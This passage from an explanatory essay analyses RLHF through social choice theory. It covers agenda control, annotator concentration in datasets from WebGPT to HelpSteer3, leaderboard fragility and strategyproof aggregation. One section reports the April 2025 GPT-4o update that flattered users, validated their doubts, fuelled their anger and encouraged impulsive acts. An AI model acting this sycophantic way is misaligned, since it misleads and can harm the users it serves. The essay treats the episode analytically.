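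With an announced order, the best option the setter can get is *x*, by proposing *x* and then *y*. This follows from Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast's 1984 proof that the setter can't get an option that the default covers. The default covers an option if a majority prefers the default to it and everything that beats the default also beats that option. Here *z* covers *w*, because *z* beats *w* and the only option that beats *z*, which is *y*, also beats *w*.

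Announcing an order can help the setter when the problem isn't manipulable. In another of the paper's examples, a majority prefers *x* to *w*, so the setter can't improve on *x*. Voters know the setter will eventually propose *x* if they hold out, so they get *x*. A setter who could commit to proposing *w* and then *y* would get *w*, because voters who rejected *w* would be left with *y*.

Whether the condition holds depends on the kind of decision. If people judge policies by their distance from an ideal point, it holds for almost every arrangement of ideal points when policies vary in three or more dimensions, even if the voters nearly agree and the setter's ideal is far from all of theirs. In one dimension, once the outcome lies between the setter's ideal and the median voter's, the setter can't move it any closer to their own. The condition also holds whenever the setter can take benefits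 from one voter and spread them among the others, and in that case the result applies to every voting rule that gives nobody a veto.

A veto protects against this kind of power. If Ana, Ben or Chloe could block proposals alone, that person could reject them all and keep *z*, so *w* would never win. Vetoes therefore limit the agenda setter on the third view, even though they look like concentrated power on the first.

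### How far repeated training fits the model

Training in rounds partly resembles this procedure. The current model is the default, and the developer chooses what to compare with it, sees the labels and then chooses the next comparisons. The developer isn't bound to a schedule announced in advance. A release date can also act as a deadline. This matters in theory because other work that Ali and colleagues discuss finds that forward-looking voters severely constrain the setter when proposals can go on forever.

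But annotators compare two texts and don't normally know what the next round will contain, so they are more like the sincere voters in the cycle than like legislators who plan ahead. This makes the setter's job easier. Richard McKelvey pointed out in 1976 that majority cycles let a setter steer such voters to almost any outcome, even with an order fixed in advance. The four-option example works on sincere voters too, since *y* beats *z*, *x* beats *y*, and *w* beats *x*.

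This could happen without anyone intending to manipulate the result. Suppose *z*, *y*, *x* and *w* are successive versions of a chatbot, and the company compares each new version only with the one before it. Every update wins two thirds of the comparisons, yet all three annotators like the latest version less than the original. Occasionally comparing new versions with much older ones would reveal the problem.

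Developers also know less than the setter in the model, who knows every legislator's preferences, because they have only a sample of noisy labels. But they are less constrained. The setter needs a majority for every step, whereas a developer can ignore a vote, reweight it or discard the round, so agenda control isn't the developer's only power, or even the most direct one.

The order of rounds matters only if the developer discards old data. If the developer trains each new reward model on the comparisons from all earlier rounds, collecting them in a different order changes nothing unless it also changes which pairs appear or how often. Within a single round, order has no effect when the comparisons are pooled for training.

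### How often each pair appears

Frequency can replace order. In the three-way cycle, a Bradley-Terry fit gives *a*, *b* and *c* equal scores if each pair comes up equally often. Now suppose the developer shows the pair *a* and *b* 60 times and each of the other two pairs 30 times, and the labels split two to one as before. Response *a* wins 50 of its 90 comparisons, *b* wins 40 of its 90, and *c* wins 30 of its 60. At the best fit, the predicted number of wins must match these totals:

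60 σ(r_a − r_b) + 30 σ(r_a − r_c) = 50

60 σ(r_b − r_a) + 30 σ(r_b − r_c) = 40

30 σ(r_c − r_a) + 30 σ(r_c − r_b) = 30

The solution is about 0.13 for *a*, 0 for *c* and −0.13 for *b*. Showing *b* against *c* twice as often instead would put *b* first, and showing *c* against *a* twice as often would put *c* first. The developer can therefore put any of the three responses first by repeating the comparison which that response wins.

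Leaving pairs out can even override a unanimous preference. If Ana, Ben and Chloe keep their rankings from the legislature but see only *w* against *x*, *x* against *y*, and *y* against *z*, each comparison splits two to one. The fitted scores then differ by ln 2 within each pair, which puts *w* above *z* by 3 ln 2, or 2.08. The model predicts that people will choose *w* over *z* 89% of the time, though all three prefer *z*. Adding comparisons between *w* and *z* narrows the gap, but *w* keeps the higher score as long as this pair comes up less than a third as often as each of the other three. The error comes from the missing comparisons, not from a limit on the reward model. The model can give each response any score, which was enough to protect unanimous preferences when everyone judged every pair.

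Duplicate responses change the frequencies indirectly. Procaccia and colleagues use the same three cyclic rankings, but with 40% of annotators holding the ranking *a*, *b*, *c* and 30% holding each of the other two. The annotators occasionally make mistakes, more often when they value two responses similarly. The table gives the share of comparisons that the response on the left wins.

| | Against *a* | Against *b* | Against *c* |
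|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | – | 64% | 45% |
| *b* | 36% | – | 64% |
| *c* | 55% | 36% | – |

With equal frequencies and negligible regularization, *a* scores 0.12 above *b*. Adding an exact copy of *c* as another opponent helps *b*, which usually beats *c*, more than *a*, which usually loses to it. In the new fit, *b* scores 0.10 above *a*, although *a* still wins 64% of the comparisons between them. Reinforcement learning can magnify these small gaps. If *a* and *b* start out equally likely and β is 10, *a* ends up 3.3 times as common as *b* without the copy, while *b* ends up 2.7 times as common as *a* with it.

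Exact copies are easy to merge, but language models more often produce near-copies that differ by a synonym or a slightly changed sentence. Procaccia and colleagues therefore define robustness to approximate clones, a property the standard fit lacks. Adding a response that is close enough to an existing one must leave every old score almost unchanged and give the new response nearly the same score as the one it resembles. They require this only when the labels reflect the true shares of preferences, because otherwise a near-copy can bring in useful new data.

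Their remedy weights each response by the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. It then multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the weights of both responses. In the example, *c* and its copy split one weight between them, so *a* leads *b* by 0.12 again. The researchers prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if annotators' values change gradually as responses change.

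The researchers also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, descriptions about romance scored highest in the original dataset, but descriptions about art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies. Under the weighted method, each topic's score stayed roughly the same across the two datasets. The researchers constructed this case with simulated annotators and draw no conclusion from it about how common the problem is in practice.

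The weights also depend on how the developer turns text into numbers, which determines how close two responses are, and on what counts as the space of all possible responses. The Paris results were similar across the several spaces the researchers tried. Still, the method replaces control over how many similar responses enter the dataset with control over what counts as similar.

### Why a rule can't simply ignore the agenda

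*Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) shows what a rule must give up so that no agenda setter can exploit it. The paper concerns yes-or-no judgments, and its opening example is a central bank whose board decides by majority.

| Board member | Will prices rise? | Will the economy grow? | If it grows, will prices rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
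| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

If the chair asks directly whether prices will rise, the board says no, but if the chair asks the other two questions instead, the board says yes to both, which logically commits it to the conclusion that prices will rise. The same problem can arise with a grading rubric, because a majority may reject a response as a whole even though a majority accepts each of the criteria that together imply approval.

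Dietrich calls a system of rules agenda-insensitive if any two agendas that contain the same question lead to the same answer to it. A system is agenda-insensitive exactly when it satisfies both independence and coherence. Independence means that the group's answer to a question depends only on people's answers to that question. A system is coherent if, when questions are added to the agenda, people could answer them in at least one way that leaves the group's answers to the old questions unchanged. If the group's answers must also be complete and consistent, and the group must adopt any set of answers that everyone shares, then only dictatorships meet all these requirements for agendas whose questions are closely enough connected. Ranking three or more options involves such an agenda, and the result in that case is again Arrow's theorem.

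So a developer who wants coherent rankings must accept either a dictator or results that depend on the agenda. The dilemma weakens if only judgments that everyone shares need protection from changes to the agenda. A rule can protect these judgments, including those that merely follow from people's answers, by always adopting one participant's complete set of answers. This doesn't require a dictator, because the participant can differ from case to case and could, for example, be someone in the middle of the range of opinion.

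Independence can also leave a group unable to decide. In *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, Vannucci (2022) considers a procedure in which the group settles the agenda first and people then rank only the options on it. Independence is enough to protect this procedure from agenda manipulation. But if the rule must also leave every result possible in a weak sense and not respond to one person alone, the only rule left is a global stalemate, which ranks all options as tied whatever people prefer. This is the constant indifference from Wilson's theorem. Vannucci leaves open whether a weaker condition than independence could give the same protection with less severe consequences.

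In the other procedure, people rank every admissible option, and the group uses the part of the combined ranking that covers the agenda. The choice of agenda then cannot change how two options compare, whatever rule combines the rankings. In the colour example, red would stay ahead of blue even if green were removed from the agenda, because people's opinions of green would still count. Some of these rules treat everyone alike and adopt any ranking that everyone shares, though they can still produce a tie when preferences conflict strongly.

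This solution is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can rank every response it might give. A reward model partly solves this because it can score any response, but it learns to do so from a sample that someone chose. Even when people can rank every option, someone has to decide which options are admissible, and Vannucci assumes that a separate procedure has already done so.

### When a refusal is always available

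The agenda, or list of available responses, can vary within limits. A chatbot can decline almost any request, so one could require every list to include a refusal. This small restriction is enough to avoid Arrow's dictator, even if the aggregation rule must choose consistently from every permitted list, follow unanimous preferences and use only people's rankings of the responses on the list.

A simple rule shows how, assuming that nobody is indifferent between responses. The rule places the responses that Ana prefers to refusing above the refusal and the rest below it, then orders each group by Ben's ranking. If everyone prefers one response to another, the rule ranks it higher, because Ana can't have put only the less preferred one above the refusal, and Ben puts them in the right order if they are in the same group. Neither person is a dictator, because Ben decides between two responses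 that Ana accepts, and Ana can put a response above the refusal when Ben would rather refuse.

If agendas could vary freely, this rule would violate independence, because the order of two responses can depend on where Ana ranks a third, the refusal. When the refusal is on every list, her opinion of it is always relevant. Ana and Ben can therefore each control a different question, which the oligarchy proof ruled out for a group that decides each pair separately.

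Chloe has no influence under this rule, and no version of it can treat all three people alike if there are at least three responses besides the refusal. If everyone ranks the refusal last, its position gives no information about how to order the others, so Arrow's theorem applies to them and one person's preferences determine their order. Under the rule above, that person is Ben. Guaranteeing several fixed responses instead of one doesn't help, because everyone could rank all of them last in the same order.

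## How concentrated influence is in real feedback data

A dataset with 1,000 annotators could still depend mostly on ten of them. To find out whether it does, one needs each annotator's label share. The effective number of annotators combines these shares into one figure:

N_eff = 1 / Σ λ_i²

Here λ_i is the label share of annotator *i*, and the sum runs over all annotators. If 40 people supply equal numbers of labels, each share is 1/40, the squared shares add up to 1/40, and the effective number is 40. If one person supplies every label, the effective number is 1.

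Now suppose that five of the 40 supply half the labels, split equally among them, and the other 35 split the rest equally. Each of the five has a share of 10%, so together they add 5 × 0.01, or 0.05, to the sum. Each of the others has a share of about 1.4%, and together they add about 0.007. The sum is 0.057, so the effective number is 17.5. Two labels drawn at random come from the same person 5.7% of the time, as they would if 17 or 18 people had done equal amounts of work.

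Dataset papers rarely report how many labels each annotator supplied, but partial information can still put an upper limit on the effective number of annotators. If *k* people supply a fraction *s* of the labels, the effective number is at most *k*/*s*². When five people supply half the labels, the limit is 20, even if thousands of others supply the rest. The effective number also equals the actual number divided by 1 + *c*², where *c* is the standard deviation of labels per annotator divided by the mean, so readers can calculate it from these summary statistics without the individual counts.

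The effective number only measures how labels are distributed among annotators. When it is low, a few people could dominate if they agreed, but it doesn't show whether they do. The annotators may still be a narrow group when it is high, since 1,000 of them may share a country, an employer and a set of guidelines.

### From 56 contractors to 6,400 annotators

In some early datasets, most labels came from a few people. *WebGPT* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained a model to answer questions by searching the web. OpenAI hired 56 contractors, and five of them supplied about half the data, including both comparisons and written demonstrations. The effective number of contractors was therefore at most 20. Contractors agreed with each other only 73% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. If the five had always agreed, they could have determined which of two responses ranked higher with little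 support from the others.

Anthropic's early data was similarly concentrated. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowd workers had supplied about 80% of the data when the company decided whom to keep working with. That puts the ceiling at 31. A united group with 80% of the labels on every pair is decisive on lists of up to four responses, by the earlier formula for the Borda count. The workers also wrote the prompts, so those with the largest label shares chose many of the topics. But there is no sign that they acted as a bloc. Workers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers on only about 63% of comparisons.

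About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that 19 of them answered a survey, in which 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. About 96% of the dataset was in English. OpenAI's customers supplied 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model, so the contractors who judged the answers did not choose most of the topics.

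OpenAI also picked these contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels, using a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. This gave the researchers influence that can't be measured by counting how many labels each contractor produced. Even if all 40 had done equal amounts of work, their judgments would still have resembled the researchers' own.

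Newer public datasets involve far more people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, and compares it with Anthropic's data and with PRISM, a 2024 dataset designed to record the preferences of a wide range of people. The table adds the average number of comparisons per annotator.

| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Mean per annotator | Median per annotator |
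|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data (2022) | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | Unknown |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 19 |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 67 |

A few very prolific annotators would usually pull the mean number of labels per annotator well above the median. In PRISM and Community Alignment, the mean is slightly below the median, which suggests that the labels are spread fairly evenly. Even if the standard deviation in Community Alignment were as large as the mean, the effective number of annotators would be about 1,800. Community Alignment's annotators come from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English.

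HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, has the largest pool of annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, recruited and managed by two contracting firms. The dataset has 40,476 samples, each with three judgments after filtering, so the average annotator accounts for about 19 judgments. The worldwide total combines four parts of the dataset that differ greatly. The last column shows the effective number of countries, calculated with the same formula as the effective number of people.

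| Part of the dataset | Largest shares of annotators | Effective number of countries |
|---|---|---|
| General | US 57%, UK 17%, Canada 11% | 2.7 |
| Science and mathematics | US 59%, UK 17%, Canada 10% | 2.6 |
| Code | US 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% | 7 |
| Multilingual | China 13%, South Korea 7%, Taiwan 6% | 21 |

The general part is the largest, with 46% of the samples, and it probably contains most of the questions on which values matter. Annotators from three English-speaking countries make up 85% of its annotator pool. Their share of the labels is similar only if annotators in different countries did similar amounts of work.

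Even a large dataset can depend on a few people for a particular language. Indonesian accounts for 2.1% of the multilingual part, or about 170 samples and 510 judgments. If each annotator contributed 19 of these judgments, the dataset's average per person, about 27 people would have supplied all of the Indonesian data. A model trained on the whole dataset may carry over preferences from other languages, but its feedback on anything specific to Indonesian would come only from those 27 people.

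### When a developer discards labels

Influence also depends on how labels are combined, which label counts don't measure. NVIDIA collected three to five judgments of each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (strong preference for one response) to 3 (strong preference for the other). It then kept the three judgments closest to each other and averaged them. If five annotators give 1, 2, 2, −2 and −3, the plain average is 0, a tie. The filter keeps 1, 2 and 2, and their rounded average is 2, a clear preference. The two annotators who disagreed, one of them strongly, have no influence on the result.

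If even the three closest judgments differed by more than two points, NVIDIA dropped the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement in the finished dataset and partly credit the filtering, so the figure doesn't show that the annotators agreed to begin with. The filter may mostly remove mistakes on factual or coding questions, but on questions about values it removes the disagreements that an aggregation rule is supposed to resolve.

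At one step in this process, a single annotator could veto a pair of responses by marking both as invalid, which removed the pair from the dataset whatever the other annotators thought. This power is much weaker than the veto in the oligarchy theorems, because it couldn't stop the trained model from giving either response.

Some researchers want to weight annotators unequally on purpose. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. In MultiPref, another preference dataset, the average reliability score is 0.646, and most annotators score between 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest scores belong mainly to people who labelled so few samples that the method couldn't estimate their reliability well. In HelpSteer2, an older NVIDIA dataset, quality varies widely even within a small group of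 annotators.

With weights like these, the formula should use shares of total weight instead of shares of labels. Weighting also risks discounting minority views, because a method that infers reliability from how often people agree with everyone else can't easily distinguish a careless annotator from a careful one with unusual values.

### What developers leave out

Public datasets are easier to examine than the data behind commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. The documents mostly describe the form of the annotation task, such as whether people compared two responses. They give little detail on how the companies selected and trained annotators, chose prompts and filtered data, or on how annotators' backgrounds might have affected the data. They often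 leave unclear who decided what the models should aim for. Chalkidis found recent documents less open about human feedback and worries that this hides the annotators' labour.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the choices developers have to make, including how many annotators to hire, whether they should represent the wider population, whether to remove people who give unexpected answers, and whether to average out disagreement. Developers make these choices in very different ways and often justify them only partly, or not at all, in their technical reports.

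These gaps matter for all three views. Outsiders need each annotator's label count to calculate the effective number, and they need the prompts and filters to tell how much the annotators had left to decide. The high concentration in WebGPT and in Anthropic's early data therefore shows what can happen when a company hires a small team, but not whether the same is true of models in 2026.

### When two votes change the winner

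Another way to look for concentrated influence is to remove some labels and see what changes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) did this for leaderboards, which rank language models. On Chatbot Arena, the best known leaderboard, a user enters a prompt, sees responses from two models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes to give each language model a score.

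Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of the ranking. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they used an approximation:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes and pick a leading model and a close rival.
2. Estimate how much the gap between the two would change if each vote counted slightly less.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
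4. Fit the scores again without those votes and check whether the order has changed.

Because of the last step, every reported reversal is real. But the approximation may miss the best set to remove, so a ranking that passes the test could still be fragile. The table shows how many removals were enough to put the second-placed model, team or player first.

| Data | Judge | Removed | Total | Share |
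|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
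| MT-bench | Experts | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the top row, two versions of GPT-4 were nearly level. The version in second place had lost one vote to the model ranked 43rd and one to the model ranked 45th, and without those two losses it came first. (One sentence in the paper reverses the original order of the two versions, but removing a model's losses raises its score, so it must have started second.)

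Upsets like these affect a model's score more than ordinary losses because of the earlier condition that predicted wins match actual wins at the best fit. Suppose the fit gives a strong model a 95% chance of beating a weak one, and it loses. Removing that vote leaves its actual wins unchanged but lowers its predicted wins by 0.95, so its score has to rise until its predicted wins from the remaining votes make up the difference. Removing a loss to an equally strong model lowers its predicted wins by only 0.5.

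The test found that the race for first place was close, not that two people controlled the leaderboard. Many other small changes could also have altered the winner. The two people's votes counted exactly as much as everyone else's and together made up 0.003% of the labels, and the pair were not decisive in the technical sense. Similarly, removing 17 of almost 110,000 basketball games changes the top team, but this doesn't mean those 17 games determined the ranking on their own.

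The test also chooses which votes to remove after seeing how they affect the ranking. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the order. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because experts judged responses to 80 carefully written questions. That may be right, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and the number of votes needed to change their order depends partly on how large the gaps between them are.

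Deliberate manipulation is a separate problem. Other researchers have shown that people can distort leaderboards by voting dishonestly, and have proposed defences such as authentication and limits on how often someone can vote. Although a tiny honest minority doesn't control a close race, a small group might if it knows the race is close and acts together.

### From leaderboards to reward models

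These results don't carry over directly to trained models. An arbitrarily small change in scores can change the winner of a leaderboard, but training usually responds more smoothly. Suppose removing two labels moves the score gap between two responses from 0.001 in favour of *a* to 0.001 in favour of *b*. If both start out equally likely and β is 10, *a*'s share of their combined probability falls from 50.25% to 49.75%. Only a model that always gave the highest-scoring response would switch completely from *a* to *b*.

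In another respect, reward models may be more sensitive than leaderboards. A leaderboard fits one score per language model, often from thousands of votes each. In Anthropic's data and in PRISM, only one annotator judged the responses to each prompt, so the reward model's scores for those responses depend on that person's choice and on what the model has learned from other prompts. A single label hardly matters if the topic is common, but a few labels may be nearly all the evidence if it is rare. Community Alignment is more useful here, because at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

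Influence functions can test this without retraining a reward model for every label. Like the approximation that Huang and colleagues used, they estimate how a result would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses them to estimate how individual labels affect a reward model's performance. The method detected biased labelling in preference datasets and could guide non-expert annotators toward experts' judgments.

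This shows that individual labels have a measurable effect on a reward model. It doesn't show how many labels one would have to remove to reverse a particular preference, let alone to change how the final chatbot behaves. Measuring the effect on the chatbot would require retraining the language model, since later training can amplify or erase a change in scores. Until someone does this for a given model, we can't infer much from the two votes on Chatbot Arena about how many annotators could change what a chatbot tells its users.

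### Whose opinions reward models resemble

Researchers can also compare the finished model, instead of the labels, with different groups of people. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on multiple-choice questions, including 493 from US opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, with higher scores becoming larger percentages. She measured how closely these percentages matched the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

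How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. On questions from PRISM, the best model scored 0.930 for all respondents and the worst scored 0.732. But the models mostly matched the same groups best. The average correlation between their rankings of the groups was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for US citizenship. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

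This pattern measures resemblance, which is none of the four meanings of influence, even though it looks like concentrated influence. Elle didn't trace the results to the people who supplied the labels. Human annotators can't fully explain the result for Ultra RM, one of the seven models, because that model comes from the UltraFeedback project, in which GPT-4 did the labelling.

The method itself could also produce some of the pattern. If a reward model gives all the answers to a question similar scores, the percentages will be nearly equal, and the model will seem closest to the most evenly divided groups, regardless of who labelled its data. Doubling every score would change the percentages without changing which answer the model scores highest. The results are good evidence that these reward models fit some groups better than others, but not that there is an oligarchy or that those groups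 supplied a large share of the labels.

### A judge with every label

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger comparison of people and language models. They surveyed nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in total, in the five countries where they later collected Community Alignment. Participants saw everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Each prompt came with a default response from Meta's Llama model and three responses the researchers had prepared, one balanced and two that leaned toward opposite values. These values were defined on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression.

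People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave almost exclusively secular and self-expressive answers in English. Only 41% of participants had preferences within the models' range, meaning that on both scales they scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on that scale. This figure doesn't measure how often the models gave people the answer they wanted. It may understate how many people are content with what models already say, because the researchers left out every case in which a participant chose the default Llama response.

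Again, this measures resemblance, so we can't tell from it whether annotators, pretraining data or company policy made the models so similar. But Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates label share from control of the agenda.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was the only judge choosing between responses to prompts from PRISM. It always picked the response that better expressed one value, such as traditional values. It supplied every label, so its label share was 100% and the effective number of annotators was 1. If label share were all that mattered, the trained model should have moved strongly toward that value.

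Fine-tuning Llama models on the judge's choices did little to make them express the value better when the responses came from ordinary sampling. The fine-tuned models beat their original versions only about half the time, with the same judge deciding which answer better expressed the value. This was true both when all the responses came from one Llama model and when they were the original PRISM responses, which came from 21 different models. When the researchers instead asked the Llama model to write four responses that "represent diverse values", the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time.

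Only the response options changed between versions, while the judge's aim and share of the labels stayed the same. With ordinary sampling, a set of four responses to the survey's prompts contained a traditional one only 15% of the time. Asking for diverse values raised this to 60%. A judge who wants a traditional answer but sees two secular ones can only pick the less secular one, and that choice teaches the model little about tradition.

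This is the most direct evidence for the third view. Even a participant who supplied all the labels had little power over a model when the options were too similar. The experiment used a simulated judge with fixed aims, which matched human labels on 86% of test comparisons for one scale and 78% for the other. The judge's errors are unlikely to explain the result, since the same judge succeeded once the options were more varied. Varying the options still leaves an agenda setter, because someone has to decide that responses should differ in their values and not, say, in their length.

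### When users' ratings changed ChatGPT

A very broad group influenced the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, described earlier, because the thumbs ratings behind its extra reward signal came from ChatGPT's users rather than a small team of contractors. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the results of its standard behaviour tests generally looked good. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and chose to trust the users.

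The update had reached all users by Friday, 25 April. Its responses flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began withdrawing the update the next day.

User ratings may not fully explain the model's flattery. OpenAI thought the update's other changes, including how the model used memory and newer data, might also have contributed. A thumbs-up records that someone liked a response, not that they preferred it to a more candid one, and the people who rate responses may not be typical users. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of people whose ratings it used, so nobody can calculate their effective number.

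The users' ratings mattered in this episode because OpenAI had chosen to include them and had set their weight. The company overruled its testers when it released the update, and overruled the ratings when it withdrew the update. Its power over the reward signals and over which model people get to use is closest to control of the agenda. Nothing in the episode looks like an oligarchy of annotators or a group with a large label share.

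Part of OpenAI's remedy for following large numbers of users too closely was to give a small group of employees more say. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, and to take hands-on testing by its experts more seriously. OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects feedback, and it planned an optional early test for users who want to comment directly.

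## Whether other aggregation rules spread influence, and at what cost

Developers could record who gave each label and combine people's preferences by a rule other than pooling. Another rule may pick a different winner from the same rankings, as in an example with 23 voters that Conitzer and colleagues give.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
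| 2 | C, B, A |

Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The head-to-head majorities form a cycle, because A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The ranked pairs rule breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins.

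All three rules treat voters alike and none has a dictator, yet each produces a different winner. An evaluation of a replacement rule therefore has to identify who gains influence under it and what everyone else gives up, as well as check whether it has a dictator.

### Rules that don't reward lying

Pooled training gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. Suppose an annotator slightly prefers response *a* and would honestly pick it 70% of the time. Over 100 labels, *a* would get 40 more picks than the alternative. If the annotator always picks *a*, it gets 100 more. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in their model of pooled training, overstating a preference always helps the annotator, and overstating it further helps more. The incentive disappears only if annotators already pick their preferred response every time.

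People can also lie about options they don't care about. In the colour example, red beats blue by 7 points to 6 because blue's three supporters rank red second. If two of them falsely put red last, red drops to 5 points and blue wins.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under nearly all voting rules with three or more options. If a rule accepts any rankings, always picks one winner and lets every option win under some set of rankings, it is strategyproof (no voter can ever gain by misreporting) only if it has a dictator, a voter whose top choice always wins. Simple majority voting between two options avoids this problem, since nobody gains by voting against their favourite.

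The theorem follows from the earlier results on oligarchies. Suppose a strategyproof rule picks *x*, and the winner becomes *y* when one person changes their ranking. That person must have ranked *x* above *y* before and *y* above *x* afterwards, because otherwise they could get a winner they prefer by reporting the other ranking. So *x* keeps winning as long as nobody moves another option above it.

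Now suppose *x* wins in one profile and *y* in another, although everyone ranks *x* against *y* the same way in both. If we move *x* and *y* to the top of every list without changing their order, *x* must still win starting from the first profile, and *y* must still win starting from the second. Both can't win, so the rule must satisfy weak independence. It must also satisfy unanimity, because if *x* wins in some profile, it still wins after moving to the top of every list, and weak independence then prevents *y* from winning whenever everyone prefers *x* to *y*. As the oligarchy proof showed, a rule that has both properties and always picks a single option has a dictator. Pooled training avoids dictators by violating independence, but a strategyproof rule can't do this because it must satisfy weak independence.

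Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the theorem to calculate what strategyproofness costs. They assume that:

- Each of *k* annotators labels a fixed set of comparisons, and the developer knows whose labels are whose.
- Each annotator values a response by a weighted sum of known features and chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities.
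- Annotators care about the trained model's behaviour and may answer as if they had different weights.
- The developer wants the highest average value across annotators, who represent the wider population.

Under these assumptions, any strategyproof method can fall short of the best achievable average by at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, on a scale where the best average is about 1. Collecting more labels doesn't help. The proof shows that such a method must either follow one annotator or always choose between the same two options.

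Suppose Ana values response *a* at 1 and response *b* at 0.99, while four other annotators value *a* at 0 and *b* at 1. The average value is 0.2 for *a* and almost 1 for *b*. A rule that follows Ana picks *a*, so it loses just under 4/5 in average value. With 99 other annotators who share the four's values, the loss would be just under 99/100.

Choosing the dictator at random usually avoids this loss, but it doesn't avoid every loss of this size. If each of the five has a favourite that nobody else values, and all five value a compromise at 0.99, the compromise never wins and the average value is 0.2 whoever is chosen.

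These are worst cases, and methods that aren't strategyproof also have bad worst cases. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that under one existing method, a single dishonest annotator can destroy nearly all the average value by exaggerating how much they care about a feature that matters to nobody.

### The median annotator

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid their own bound by adding an assumption that allows them to use medians. Conitzer and colleagues use ratings to explain the advantage of a median. Suppose two people give a response 6 out of 10, and a third thinks it deserves 3. The third person can pull the average down from 5 to 4 by reporting 0 instead of 3, but the median is 6 either way.

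The algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, applies this to the weights behind people's preferences. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best fits one person's labels.

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from their own labels, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, find the range of medians that these estimates allow.
3. Train the model that does best under the least favourable of those medians.

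The added assumption is that the developer can adjust each feature independently. If the median weight on directness is positive, the best model is as direct as possible, and if it is negative, as indirect as possible. With exact estimates and an odd number of annotators, this is a majority vote on each feature, which is why annotators can't gain by lying. Real features often depend on each other; for example, a more detailed answer is usually longer.

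With *k* annotators, *d* features and *n* labels per annotator, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), so four times as many labels per annotator roughly halve it. The loss in average value is at most proportional to √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*), if we ignore how well the labels cover the possible behaviours. To keep the second term the same when the number of annotators doubles, each must supply four times as many labels, for a total of eight times as many. The constants are unspecified, so we can't calculate from this guarantee how many labels a real developer would need.

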